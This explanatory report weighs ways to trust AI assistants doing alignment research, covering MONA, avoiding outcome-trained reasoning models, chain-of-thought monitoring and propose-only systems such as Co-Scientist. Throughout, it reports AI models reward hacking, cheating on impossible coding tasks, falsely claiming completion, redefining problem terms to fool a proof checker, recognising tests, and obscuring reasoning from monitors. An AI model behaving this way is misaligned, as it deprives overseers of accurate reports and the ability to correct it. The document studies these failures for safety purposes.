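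MONA does let an assistant do more than imitate its overseer, however. Suppose the overseer can correctly estimate how well she would do after each possible action. An agent that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus that estimate will do at least as well as she would. In practice, people can often recognise a good experiment they wouldn't have thought of. The guarantee depends on accurate estimates, which are easier to make for a routine fine-tuning experiment than for a new theory of why models deceive.

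One critic of process supervision accepts that it solves a narrow problem, which is that training can reinforce harmful actions because they led to good results later. The critic's main objection is that an assistant trained this way has no incentive to make the project succeed and aims only for a step that will look good to an auditor, who knows much less about the project than the assistant does.

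Suppose the assistant has read the logs of 40 failed runs on the deception project, suspects that the order of the training examples matters, and proposes repeating the 17th run with the order reversed. An overseer who hasn't read the logs could not tell this proposal from many equally odd ones, so training would do little to favor the useful one. She might have to redo much of the work to judge it properly. The critic expects this problem to be worst for exploratory steps, whose value lies in what they might reveal, and doubts that an AI supervised this way could achieve anything significant.

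This is a serious objection to using MONA for open-ended research. The assistant could explain its reasons, and the overseer could get help from other AI systems, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations also give the assistant more opportunity to mislead. The objection is weaker for work like Chen and colleagues' experiments, where a proposal is a short description of a training method and an experienced researcher can usually see the point of it.

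The critic also doubts that MONA prevents a model from acquiring long-term goals. To predict what an overseer will approve, a capable model has to predict what she expects to happen next, and it could develop preferences about those events. Such preferences would usually help it earn approval, so training would not remove them. The danger grows if each step includes hours of private reasoning, because the model gets more practice at planning. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to remove an incentive, so they and the critic disagree more about how much of the risk MONA covers than about how it works.

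A model can still hack within a single step. In the programming task, it could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. On the deception project, "improve the honesty score overnight" would be far too large a step, because the assistant could choose the data, train the model and hide the imitations before anyone looked. "Write 50 training conversations" would be small enough for someone to read the result, but steps of that size would require many more judgements in training.

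Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, and expected MONA to become necessary once reward hacks were too hard to detect or patch. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. A laboratory that plans to rely on an assistant's safety research might reasonably decide that this exception applies to its work.

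### Later and larger tests

Part of the idea is already widely used. When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies, each reply is one step, and people rate it before it has any long-term effect. This gives little evidence about research agents, whose useful work can take hundreds of steps.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) comes closer to supervising research steps. The researchers used language models to extract research goals and grading rubrics from published papers. They then trained a model to write research plans, rewarding it for satisfying the rubrics, without running the planned experiments. Machine-learning experts judged the model's plans to be better after training, and training on one field also improved plans in others.

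The result suggests that approval in advance can teach a model something about planning research, which is encouraging given the critic's doubts. But the experts' judgments and the rubrics both measured how good the plans looked, and nobody carried the plans out to see which produced knowledge. Since each plan was a single step, the study also couldn't test whether the method prevents multi-step hacks.

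A test with a working agent was less encouraging. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that was rewarded for its final result and for individual steps, which an automated judge scored. After the 30th training update, its step scores kept rising while its results got worse. It still used its tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a finished edit. An alignment assistant with the same fault would read papers and check data but often stop before reaching a conclusion.

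To deal with the problem, the researchers reduced the weight of the step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30, so that only the final result counted from then on. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on results throughout. This remedy is the opposite of MONA's, and a team that distrusts its outcome measure couldn't use it. It would have to improve the judge instead, for example so that the judge no longer approves further preparation once the assistant has enough evidence to proceed.

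No published study appears to compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on an agent that does real research over many steps. Chen and colleagues' deception experiments would be a suitable setting. Researchers could train one assistant on approval alone and another on approval plus the benchmark score, then use honesty tests that neither assistant had seen to compare the methods each proposed.

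## Doing without reasoning models trained on outcomes

MONA is a training method, so it is of little use to safety researchers who work with models that others have already trained. These researchers can still choose which models to use, and one proposal is that they avoid any model whose developer trained its reasoning with reinforcement learning on outcomes.

### What the rule would exclude

The rule would exclude OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the many later models that learned to reason the same way. It would allow a language model that had only been pretrained, or one fine-tuned on examples of good work. A team could put such a model in a scaffold that prompts it to write out its steps, calls it hundreds of times or connects it to a search engine, because none of this changes the model's training.

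The closest published case for the rule is *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post from late 2024 addressed to laboratories rather than safety researchers. It accepts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that human raters prefer, as long as this doesn't greatly increase a model's abilities. It opposes "open-ended" reinforcement learning, which makes models more capable by rewarding them for solving hard problems.

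A safety team that did without reasoning models trained on outcomes wouldn't stop any laboratory from training them, so the benefit would have to come from an assistant whose work the team could trust more.

### The case for avoiding outcome training

Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing text that people wrote, so it puts little pressure on the model to exceed human ability. According to the post, a pretrained model also has no incentive to plan ahead, because training scores each small piece of text by how well it continues what came before. Such a model produces many falsehoods, but the post's author had seen only naive ones, none of which served a longer plan.

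Rewarding the final answer also reinforces everything the model wrote before it. The model is therefore rewarded for planning and for any private notation that helps it later, including text that looks like ordinary logic but carries extra information. Human ability also no longer naturally limits the model, because it is learning to solve problems instead of imitating people.

If asked to write training data for the deception project, a pretrained model would produce something like the data in published papers, while an outcome-trained model would produce whatever tended to raise scores on similar tasks. The outcome-trained model's data would probably be better on average, but also more likely to include imitations of the benchmark's questions.

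Bengio suspects that reinforcement learning causes much of the agents' misbehaviour. Unlike the post, he makes no exception for RLHF, because raters can be deceived as well as flattered. When a reader of the post asked why RLHF wouldn't also encourage strategic lying, the author replied that planning helps to solve a hard problem but does little to make a passage more pleasing. That is plausible for a short reply, but less so when a rater scores a whole research report.

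According to TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), Bengio also sees a conflict between precise goals and vague rules. An agent told to win a hacking contest has an exact goal but only general instructions about good conduct, so a capable one may interpret those instructions in a way that lets it cheat. He expects that developers who correct such behaviours one at a time will keep encountering new ones.

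*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to reward hack became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, the kind of work a research assistant would mostly do.

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that a model scores higher under almost any reward function if it is willing to misbehave when nobody will find out. A contributor to *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* replies that a model can learn that lying is bad the same way it learns that correct mathematics is good. He expected the big companies to correct o3's dishonesty very soon. His argument works where graders can recognise a lie as easily as a wrong sum, but in alignment research they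 often can't.

### The reply from visible reasoning

The main reply is that, although outcome training makes any given model riskier, the comparison should be between models of equal ability. A participant in the discussion of the 2024 post gave the example of a large model and a small one learning addition modulo 5, where 6 + 2 gives 3 because dividing 8 by 5 leaves a remainder of 3. The large model learns to produce the answer directly. The small one can't, so its developer rewards the whole chain of thought whenever the answer is right, and the model learns to work step by step.

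Both models now do the task equally well, but only the small one writes out its steps. It failed at the task before it learned to do this, so its answers probably depend on the steps. Testers can check by replacing one step with a plausible error and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also paraphrase or translate the text partway through, which should destroy any code hidden in the wording.

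Monitoring experiments support part of this reply. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a language model that read o3-mini's reasoning could detect reward hacks far better than one that saw only o3-mini's actions and outputs. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than o3-mini. A safety team could therefore monitor a model that the rule forbids with one that it allows.

The post's author answered that a developer can get visible reasoning by prompting an ordinary language model, without training it on outcomes. His opponent doubted that such a model would ever be good at long chains of reasoning. To match the small model's results, a developer would need a larger one that did more of its thinking internally. The author agreed that his preferred systems would be much weaker. He considered this an advantage because he wanted slower progress, though it would be a disadvantage for a safety team in a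 hurry.

Another participant objected that the written steps are only a projection of the model's internal computation, which stays as opaque as before. He recalled an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Claude to behave badly and its chain of thought contained poor excuses. A reader who didn't already know the behaviour was bad might have believed them.

The readability of a model's reasoning also depends on what the developer rewards. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes a reinforcement learning stage that scored only the model's actions, to put as little pressure on its reasoning as possible. This is an argument for outcome training over some forms of process supervision, because a model whose private reasoning is scored can learn to make it look good. OpenAI's monitoring researchers saw benefits from adding a monitor to the reward when training was light. With more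 training, Rogero reports, models can learn to obscure their reasoning and keep reward hacking. MONA avoids this problem if the overseer scores only proposals and actions.

The reply has become weaker for the newest models. OpenAI found in 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, though that finding doesn't show that outcome training is the reason. Participants in the 2024 discussion had already mentioned techniques that shorten a chain of thought by moving more of the work into the model's internal state, and developers can choose whether to use them. Monitoring was still catching obvious cases of cheating last summer. METR praised OpenAI for detecting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating internally, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

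### Cheating on impossible tasks

One way to measure how readily a model cheats is to give it a programming task that it can't complete honestly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two such results from developers' own reports. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

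Anthropic ran its test both with and without an instruction not to cheat. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results:

| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

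The default rate barely changed between models, but the instruction worked much better on Opus 4.7 than on Opus 4.6. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per condition. If there were 40, a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and Mythos Preview's apparent improvement on the default test is a difference of three attempts.

Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always help. The summary site *Reward Hacking* reports that in a similar test with a graphical interface, this instruction cut Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. METR saw something similar in 2025, and Rogero reproduces its results for a task on which the model hacked 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and asking for methods the designer had likely intended raised the rate to 95%.

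The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 7%, so the newer model made false claims about four times as often. But such figures depend heavily on the definition of a lie. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5's rate on an impossible coding task fell from 57% to 2.1% under a stricter definition of deception.

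Impossible tasks are meant to provoke cheating, and the rates in ordinary work are much lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in 0.251% of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Making up research results was one of OpenAI's examples. Suppose a team gave such a model 163 separate tasks, one for each training method that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed for deception. If the same rate applied to each task independently, the chance of at least one serious incident would be

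1 − (1 − 0.00251)¹⁶³ ≈ 34%.

One invented result among 163 might not change the project's conclusion, unless it belonged to the method that scored highest. A reward hack is more likely than an average result to belong to that method.

The developers don't regard these rates as alarming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 finds no new concerning alignment properties in that model and refers to an assessment that Claude Fable 5 poses very low alignment risk. A model can pose little danger of escaping human control and still report carelessly on its own experiments.

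### Recognising a test

A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently in real use, which makes good test results harder to trust. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Comparing a model at different points in one run is more informative than comparing products, because the pretraining is the same. This comparison still doesn't show which rewards caused the rise, or whether the model would have behaved worse if it had not recognised the test.

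Released models haven't become steadily more likely to write in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. Forkast reports that Apollo found this in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure could mean that the newer model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often.

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a good score would count against it. *GPT5.5 released* reports that the model was accurate in 99.6% of answers on one such test, but that in 52% of the relevant samples it also wrote that it seemed to be in an alignment evaluation. For a team choosing an assistant, the 99.6% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model wouldn't hold back on real safety research.

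### Is outcome training the cause?

The results for Claude and GPT models lack a control group. Nobody has published the rate for an otherwise identical Opus 4.7 without outcome training, and such a model might fail these tasks in another way, such as by confidently writing a program that doesn't work.

Training experiments are better evidence. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes reinforcement learning in environments with built-in loopholes. Almost all the models learned to exploit the loopholes, whether they started as base, instruction-following or reasoning models. In some environments a model found the loophole by chance, received a reward and then used it more and more. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which a person's instructions to o3 conflicted with the grading program. The model favoured the grader,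 and more strongly as training went on.

Both experiments indicate that outcome-based reinforcement learning amplifies cheating when the score rewards it. They give less evidence of how often this would happen with well-built tasks. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning in 2026 over what its models were learning from the data, so the company seems to think the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

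Other kinds of training can also produce reward hacking. Rogero gives the example of image classifiers trained to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans, without reinforcement learning. The classifiers learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A language model fine-tuned on labelled research plans could learn a similar shortcut.

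*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) generalises the point by proving, from five assumptions, that an optimised agent will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. The result holds for RLHF and for DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It builds on an economic model of employees who neglect whatever their pay doesn't depend on.

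A simple version shows the effect. Suppose an assistant divides one unit of effort between raising the benchmark score and making sure that the method works elsewhere, that each kind of effort has diminishing returns, and that the evaluation gives the second a weight of w. The assistant maximises

√(effort on the score) + w × √(effort on generality),

and so spends a share of w² / (1 + w²) on generality. If the team values both equally, w should be 1 and the share should be half. An evaluation that gives generality half its proper weight reduces the share to 20%, and one that ignores it reduces the share to zero.

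This calculation depends on how hard the training optimises and what the score leaves out, not on whether the training uses reinforcement learning. Avoiding outcome-trained models should therefore reduce reward hacking, because outcome training optimises hard for narrow scores, but a team can't assume that the models it still uses are free of it.

### What a team would lose

Outcome training has produced large gains on problems with checkable answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning on final answers, without first training on worked examples, raised its base model's score on a school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

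Researchers disagree about whether training on outcomes adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that base models caught up with their outcome-trained versions, and often overtook them, when each model had many attempts at a problem and needed only one success. Researchers at NVIDIA countered the same year that longer training produced solutions the base model didn't reach even with many attempts.

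For a safety team, the first view would make the loss partly recoverable. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, 22 attempts have a 90% chance of including at least one right answer. But the team also has to find the right answer among the 22. If the task is to write a training script, running the code will often show which attempts work. There is no such test for 22 competing explanations of why a model lies less after fine-tuning, so a person would have to think through each one.

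Performance would drop more on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose a project takes 50 steps, and an outcome-trained model gets each step right 99% of the time while an ordinary one manages 95%. Without corrections along the way, the first completes the project about 61% of the time and the second about 8%. These rates are illustrative, but a modest difference on single questions could similarly determine whether an assistant can run experiments overnight. If a person checked each step, which would take time, the gap would narrow to roughly the difference between 99% and 95%.

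Cheating also makes outcome-trained models look more useful than they are. Rogero cites a review by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, in which an AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks of either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. A team that compares models by their published scores would therefore overestimate what it loses by doing without outcome-trained models.

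The loss is therefore probably small for suggesting ideas and criticising drafts, moderate for writing short programs, and large for unattended work like that done by Chen and colleagues' agents. A predictor such as Scientist AI might choose experiments well, but someone would still have to run them.

### Formal checkers

A developer could restrict outcome training to problems that a formal checker can grade, such as mathematical proofs that a program verifies line by line. A model can't earn reward from such a checker through flattery or a wrong proof. The 2024 post's author agrees that training on mathematics is less dangerous than training to accomplish things in the world, though he thinks it could still encourage strategic thinking.

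An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how a checker can fail. Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes 100 agents that worked together on 71 hard math problems. They solved 37 correctly in under an hour. One agent then found it could get a solution accepted without proving anything by redefining the terms in the problem. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34, often with a single line of code. Some agents noticed the fraud and alerted the human supervisors through a bug-reporting tool.

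These agents were in use rather than in training, but if a developer had been rewarding every accepted solution, 48% of the rewards would have reinforced the trick. People can close this loophole by locking the definitions, so a formal checker is still much harder to cheat than a benchmark. But it also covers much less of alignment research. In the deception project, it could confirm that a program calculates the closed fraction correctly, but not that a model with a high closed fraction is honest.

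The benefit to a research assistant would depend on whether skill at proofs carries over to experimental work. If it does, habits such as planning many steps ahead may carry over too.

### Imitating an outcome-trained model

A developer could instead collect an outcome-trained model's transcripts, remove the bad ones and fine-tune an ordinary model to imitate the rest. The new model would gain much of the first model's ability without ever being rewarded for a result. DeepSeek found that a smaller model scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition after imitating the company's larger reasoning model, compared with 47.0% when it was trained on outcomes instead.

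Imitation can pass on faults too. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to Rogero, OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to produce a "nerdy" personality, which happened to score replies that mentioned such creatures more highly. Developers then fine-tuned new models on the resulting text, which spread the habit. A tendency to choose training data that resembles the test would be much harder to notice in a transcript than mentions of goblins.

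Filtering out transcripts that contain reward hacks would help, but probably not enough. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale for the exploit. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts contained a hack and a filter removed only those with a written rationale, 28 would remain among 928, or 3%. The new model would still learn from those 28, in which a reader would be least likely to notice the hack.

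Training a model only to imitate gives it less incentive to find new hacks than further outcome training would. But the model would still break the rule as supporters intend it, because outcome-based rewards shaped the reasoning it copies. Newer base models may have the same problem if their pretraining data include text from reasoning models.

### Older models

The simplest way to follow the rule is to use a model from before developers trained reasoning on outcomes. The rule still excludes some older models, such as o1. GPT-5.4 makes false claims less often than GPT-5.5, which is a reason to prefer it for some work, but that doesn't make it an ordinary language model.

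Researchers have had years to study the faults of a model from 2023 or early 2024, and its lies are more likely to be naive. But it would make more honest mistakes, write worse code and lose track of long projects sooner. On the deception project, it could suggest variations on a training method or criticise a draft, while people or a newer model did the programming.

Dividing the work this way could protect the most important decisions if the older model or a person chose the tests and the newer model never saw them. But the older model couldn't reliably evaluate experiments it didn't understand, so its approval would add little to the team's own.

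## Assistants that propose while humans run the experiments

The assistant proposes, and people decide what to do and then do it. A team already works this way if it takes ideas from an older model and leaves the programming to people, and the same arrangement works with the newest models, however their developers trained them. It limits what the assistant can do directly, but it doesn't make the assistant's advice good. How much work it adds for people depends on how much of the preparation the assistant may do before they take over.

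### Three grades of proposal

At the lowest grade the assistant suggests only hypotheses. At the next it also designs the experiment. At the highest it also writes the code, which a person reads and runs. On the deception project, the researcher's part might look like this:

| The assistant supplies | The researcher sees | The researcher decides |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis | "The model lies under pressure because its training data rarely show anyone disagreeing politely" | Whether the idea is worth testing, and every detail of the test |
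| A hypothesis and a design | A two-page plan that lists the training data, the comparison groups and the benchmarks | Whether the test could prove the idea wrong, and how to build it |
| A hypothesis, a design and code | The plan, several hundred lines of code and a script that generates conversations | Whether the code matches the plan, and whether to run it |

At the lowest grade, the researcher writes the training conversations herself, so they can't include imitations of the MASK benchmark's questions unless she writes them. At the second grade, the plan might call for "realistic pressure scenarios", and she would probably notice while writing them that they were starting to resemble MASK. At the third, she would have to spot the resemblance in thousands of generated conversations, of which she might read 20. Researchers find some of the flaws in their work by doing it themselves, and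 they do less of it at each successive grade.

Chen and colleagues' agents already produce documents that would suit the third grade. Before each training run, an agent writes a short paper describing the method, the reasons for it and the data. The paper is frozen before any results come in, and an automated monitor rejects code that differs materially from what the paper describes. A team could keep this process and have a person read the paper and start the run.

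The grades don't specify who interprets the results. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, suggests biology experiments, analyses the resulting data and revises its hypotheses. People do the bench work, but if they followed every suggestion, they would simply be carrying out the system's decisions, as the software scaffold around an AI agent does.

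### How Co-Scientist arrives at a hypothesis

Google's Co-Scientist is the best-documented system of this kind. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as built for a "scientist-in-the-loop". Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 19 May 2026 that *Nature* had published the work.

A scientist enters a research goal and any constraints. A supervisor program then divides the work among several agents, all copies of the language model Gemini with different instructions. The generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists. The reflection agent checks the drafts for errors and novelty. In tests of the separate parts, giving this agent a search tool prevented hypotheses that seemed new only because the model had made something up.

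A ranking agent then sets hypotheses against each other in pairs and decides each contest through another simulated debate. The results feed into Elo ratings, which chess players also use. In the usual version, a hypothesis with rating R_A should beat one with rating R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A hypothesis with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of the time. An evolution agent rewrites the leading hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending them, and the new versions enter the tournament. Other agents group near-duplicates and collect recurring criticisms for later rounds to take into account. At the end, the scientist gets a ranked list and an overview.

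Ratings rose steadily with computing time across 203 research goals, with no sign of levelling off. But the judge in these debates is also Gemini, so a high rating means that Gemini tends to favour the hypothesis over its rivals. Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings aren't based on any independent ground truth. They also asked biomedical experts to rank the outputs of four systems on 11 goals, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, which is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

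Co-Scientist only makes proposals, but it is thoroughly agentic internally. It plans, divides up tasks, searches the web and keeps a memory between rounds. The restriction applies only when the report reaches the scientist. Unlike the restrictions on LawZero's Predictor, it does not affect training, so Gemini still has whatever tendencies it acquired there when it writes hypotheses.

Some planned improvements would loosen even that restriction. Gottweis and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning from experimental feedback, which would reward the system when a laboratory confirmed its hypotheses. This would be outcome-based training, and the outcome would depend on people reading the system's arguments and acting on them. Gottweis and colleagues also foresee connecting Co-Scientist to automated laboratories, which would mean it was no longer a propose-only assistant.

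### What the laboratory tests found

In the largest set of tests, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists read the 30 top-ranked suggestions and picked five for testing on cancer cells in the laboratory. Three inhibited the cells and two did little or nothing.

The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this disease, and experts picked three. One of these, KIRA6, worked. The usual measure is the concentration that halves cell growth, so a lower figure means a stronger effect. For KIRA6, that concentration was 10 nanomolar in one line of leukaemia cells and 180 in a control line without leukaemia. This 18-fold difference is the headline result, but the figures for the other three leukaemia lines were 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so two of the four were less sensitive to the drug than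 the control cells.

Of seven drug combinations, five worked better than the same drugs used separately in one cell line and three did in another, but only two did in both.

For liver fibrosis, experts selected three of Co-Scientist's suggested targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who ran the tests, had picked two other drugs from his own reading, and neither worked. This is encouraging, but five drugs is a tiny sample. If exactly two of the five were going to work and their source made no difference, there would be a 3 in 10 chance that both were among Co-Scientist's three.

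In the most striking case, the microbiologist José Penadés had already done the experiments. He had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread antibiotic resistance, and hadn't yet published the answer. When he described the problem to Co-Scientist, it returned five explanations within two days, with his at the top. He thought the tool would have saved his team years. But much of that decade went into showing that the explanation was right, and Penadés already knew which problem was worth posing.

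*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* takes the sensible view that such results show the system produced candidates that held up in laboratory dishes after experts had guided it, but not that it discovered a treatment. The results also provide little information about the suggestions the experts passed over, which a team would need to know about before deciding how many proposals to follow up.

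### What happens to AI ideas when people carry them out

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested ordinary proposals at a larger scale. In an earlier study, Si and colleagues collected research ideas about language models from experts and from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). Expert readers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the AI ideas higher.

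For the new study they recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen got an idea from a person and 24 from the AI. The researchers could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but not the central method. Each had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, which took an average of 103 hours. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

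| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four ratings. The AI ideas also ended up below the human ideas, but the evidence for this is weaker. The difference is significant on most ratings when each review counts as a separate observation, but not when each idea does. The second method is safer because four or five reviews of the same project are hardly independent. Careless work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain the results, since reviewers found the projects in both groups equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same marks.

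Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and newer models may well have better ideas. Only six of the 43 projects were about safety. The finding about readers is more likely to hold up. Their ratings before the experiments were mostly weak predictors of ratings afterwards, and the AI ideas that seemed more exciting beforehand tended to turn out less exciting.

That matters a great deal to a propose-only team, because choosing among proposals is the main thing its people do. Suppose that the correlation between how good a proposal looks and how good it is were 0.2, and that a researcher picked the best-looking of ten. On average her choice would be

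0.2 × 1.54 ≈ 0.31

standard deviations better than a random one, where 1.54 is the expected lead of the best of ten if quality follows a bell curve. Running all ten and keeping the winner would get her the full 1.54, if the tests were accurate. Good judgement about proposals is worth having, but cheap experiments are worth more.

### Where validation is slow and where it isn't

Google DeepMind similarly argues that, across science, agents have made ideas plentiful, but testing them remains slow and expensive. Scientists already wait for time in busy facilities, and cells grow no faster than before. Errors in proposals lengthen the wait. Vivek Natarajan, one of Co-Scientist's leads, warns that one made-up claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole proposal, and that it may take a scientist with deep expertise to catch it.

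Under these conditions, a biologist loses very little from a propose-only rule, because people have to do most of the bench work anyway. An assistant that could start experiments by itself would still mostly be waiting for the same incubators.

In mathematics and computer science, unlike biomedicine, a computer can do much of the checking. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with fields where checking a candidate takes almost no effort, and where systems have made progress on old problems by generating and scoring huge numbers of attempts. The deception project is much closer to those fields. Chen and colleagues' training runs take about 30 minutes, so if a researcher has to approve each one, the researcher could easily be the slowest part of the loop. Co-Scientist's record in biology is therefore a poor guide to how much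 the same rule would slow alignment research.

Some alignment research takes longer to check. A half-hour run cannot settle whether a method will keep a much more capable model honest, so the team would have to wait for evidence on such questions whether a human or the assistant started the experiments.

### What agents achieve when they run the experiments

Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study shows what a team might give up by having humans run the experiments. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a literature survey, a forum for their findings and a leaderboard. Across all runs they proposed 1,601 methods. The best method for each failure closed between 26% (flattery of users) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score; for deception, it closed 82%. For all ten failures, the best method also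 beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Together they submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

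Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between researchers and agents isn't direct. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents saw every score and tried again. The scoring adds to the researchers' disadvantage, because an idea must improve every benchmark to score above zero. An agent would see which benchmark hadn't improved and fix the problem, as would a researcher who was allowed to. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

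Making more attempts also improves the best result by chance. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best-scoring one would appear about 8 points better than it was. People submitted about four ideas per failure, and the best of four would appear about 3 points better.

If the agents typically needed most of a working day to overtake the best human idea, their first proposals were usually behind it. They won by running experiments and learning from the results. Under a propose-only rule, the assistant couldn't run experiments and could learn from results only as fast as people produced them. The study has no group in which an AI proposed experiments, people ran them and the AI received the results. That group would be the most useful one for judging this design.

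Human direction didn't seem to help the agents either. Thirty further runs that each began from one of the researchers' ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and then refine the methods the agents find. This nearly reverses the propose-only arrangement, since people would mainly decide what to measure.

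Some restrictions had little effect on the agents' results. The team detected no loss when it cut off the agents' internet access in a run on flattery, but removing the shared forum lowered the result from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each restriction was tested in a single run. In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 was allowed only to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, not to invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

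The automatic checks also passed the winning methods for five of the failures, including deception, even though these methods made the models 9.5 to 12 points worse at following instructions. The check on general ability had so few test questions that it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A researcher looking at the same figures might have asked for a larger test.

### Research that no benchmark can score

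The agents in that study always had access to their score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question each, and asked one of the original researchers to grade each result like a conference submission. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data starts to receive data unlike its training data.

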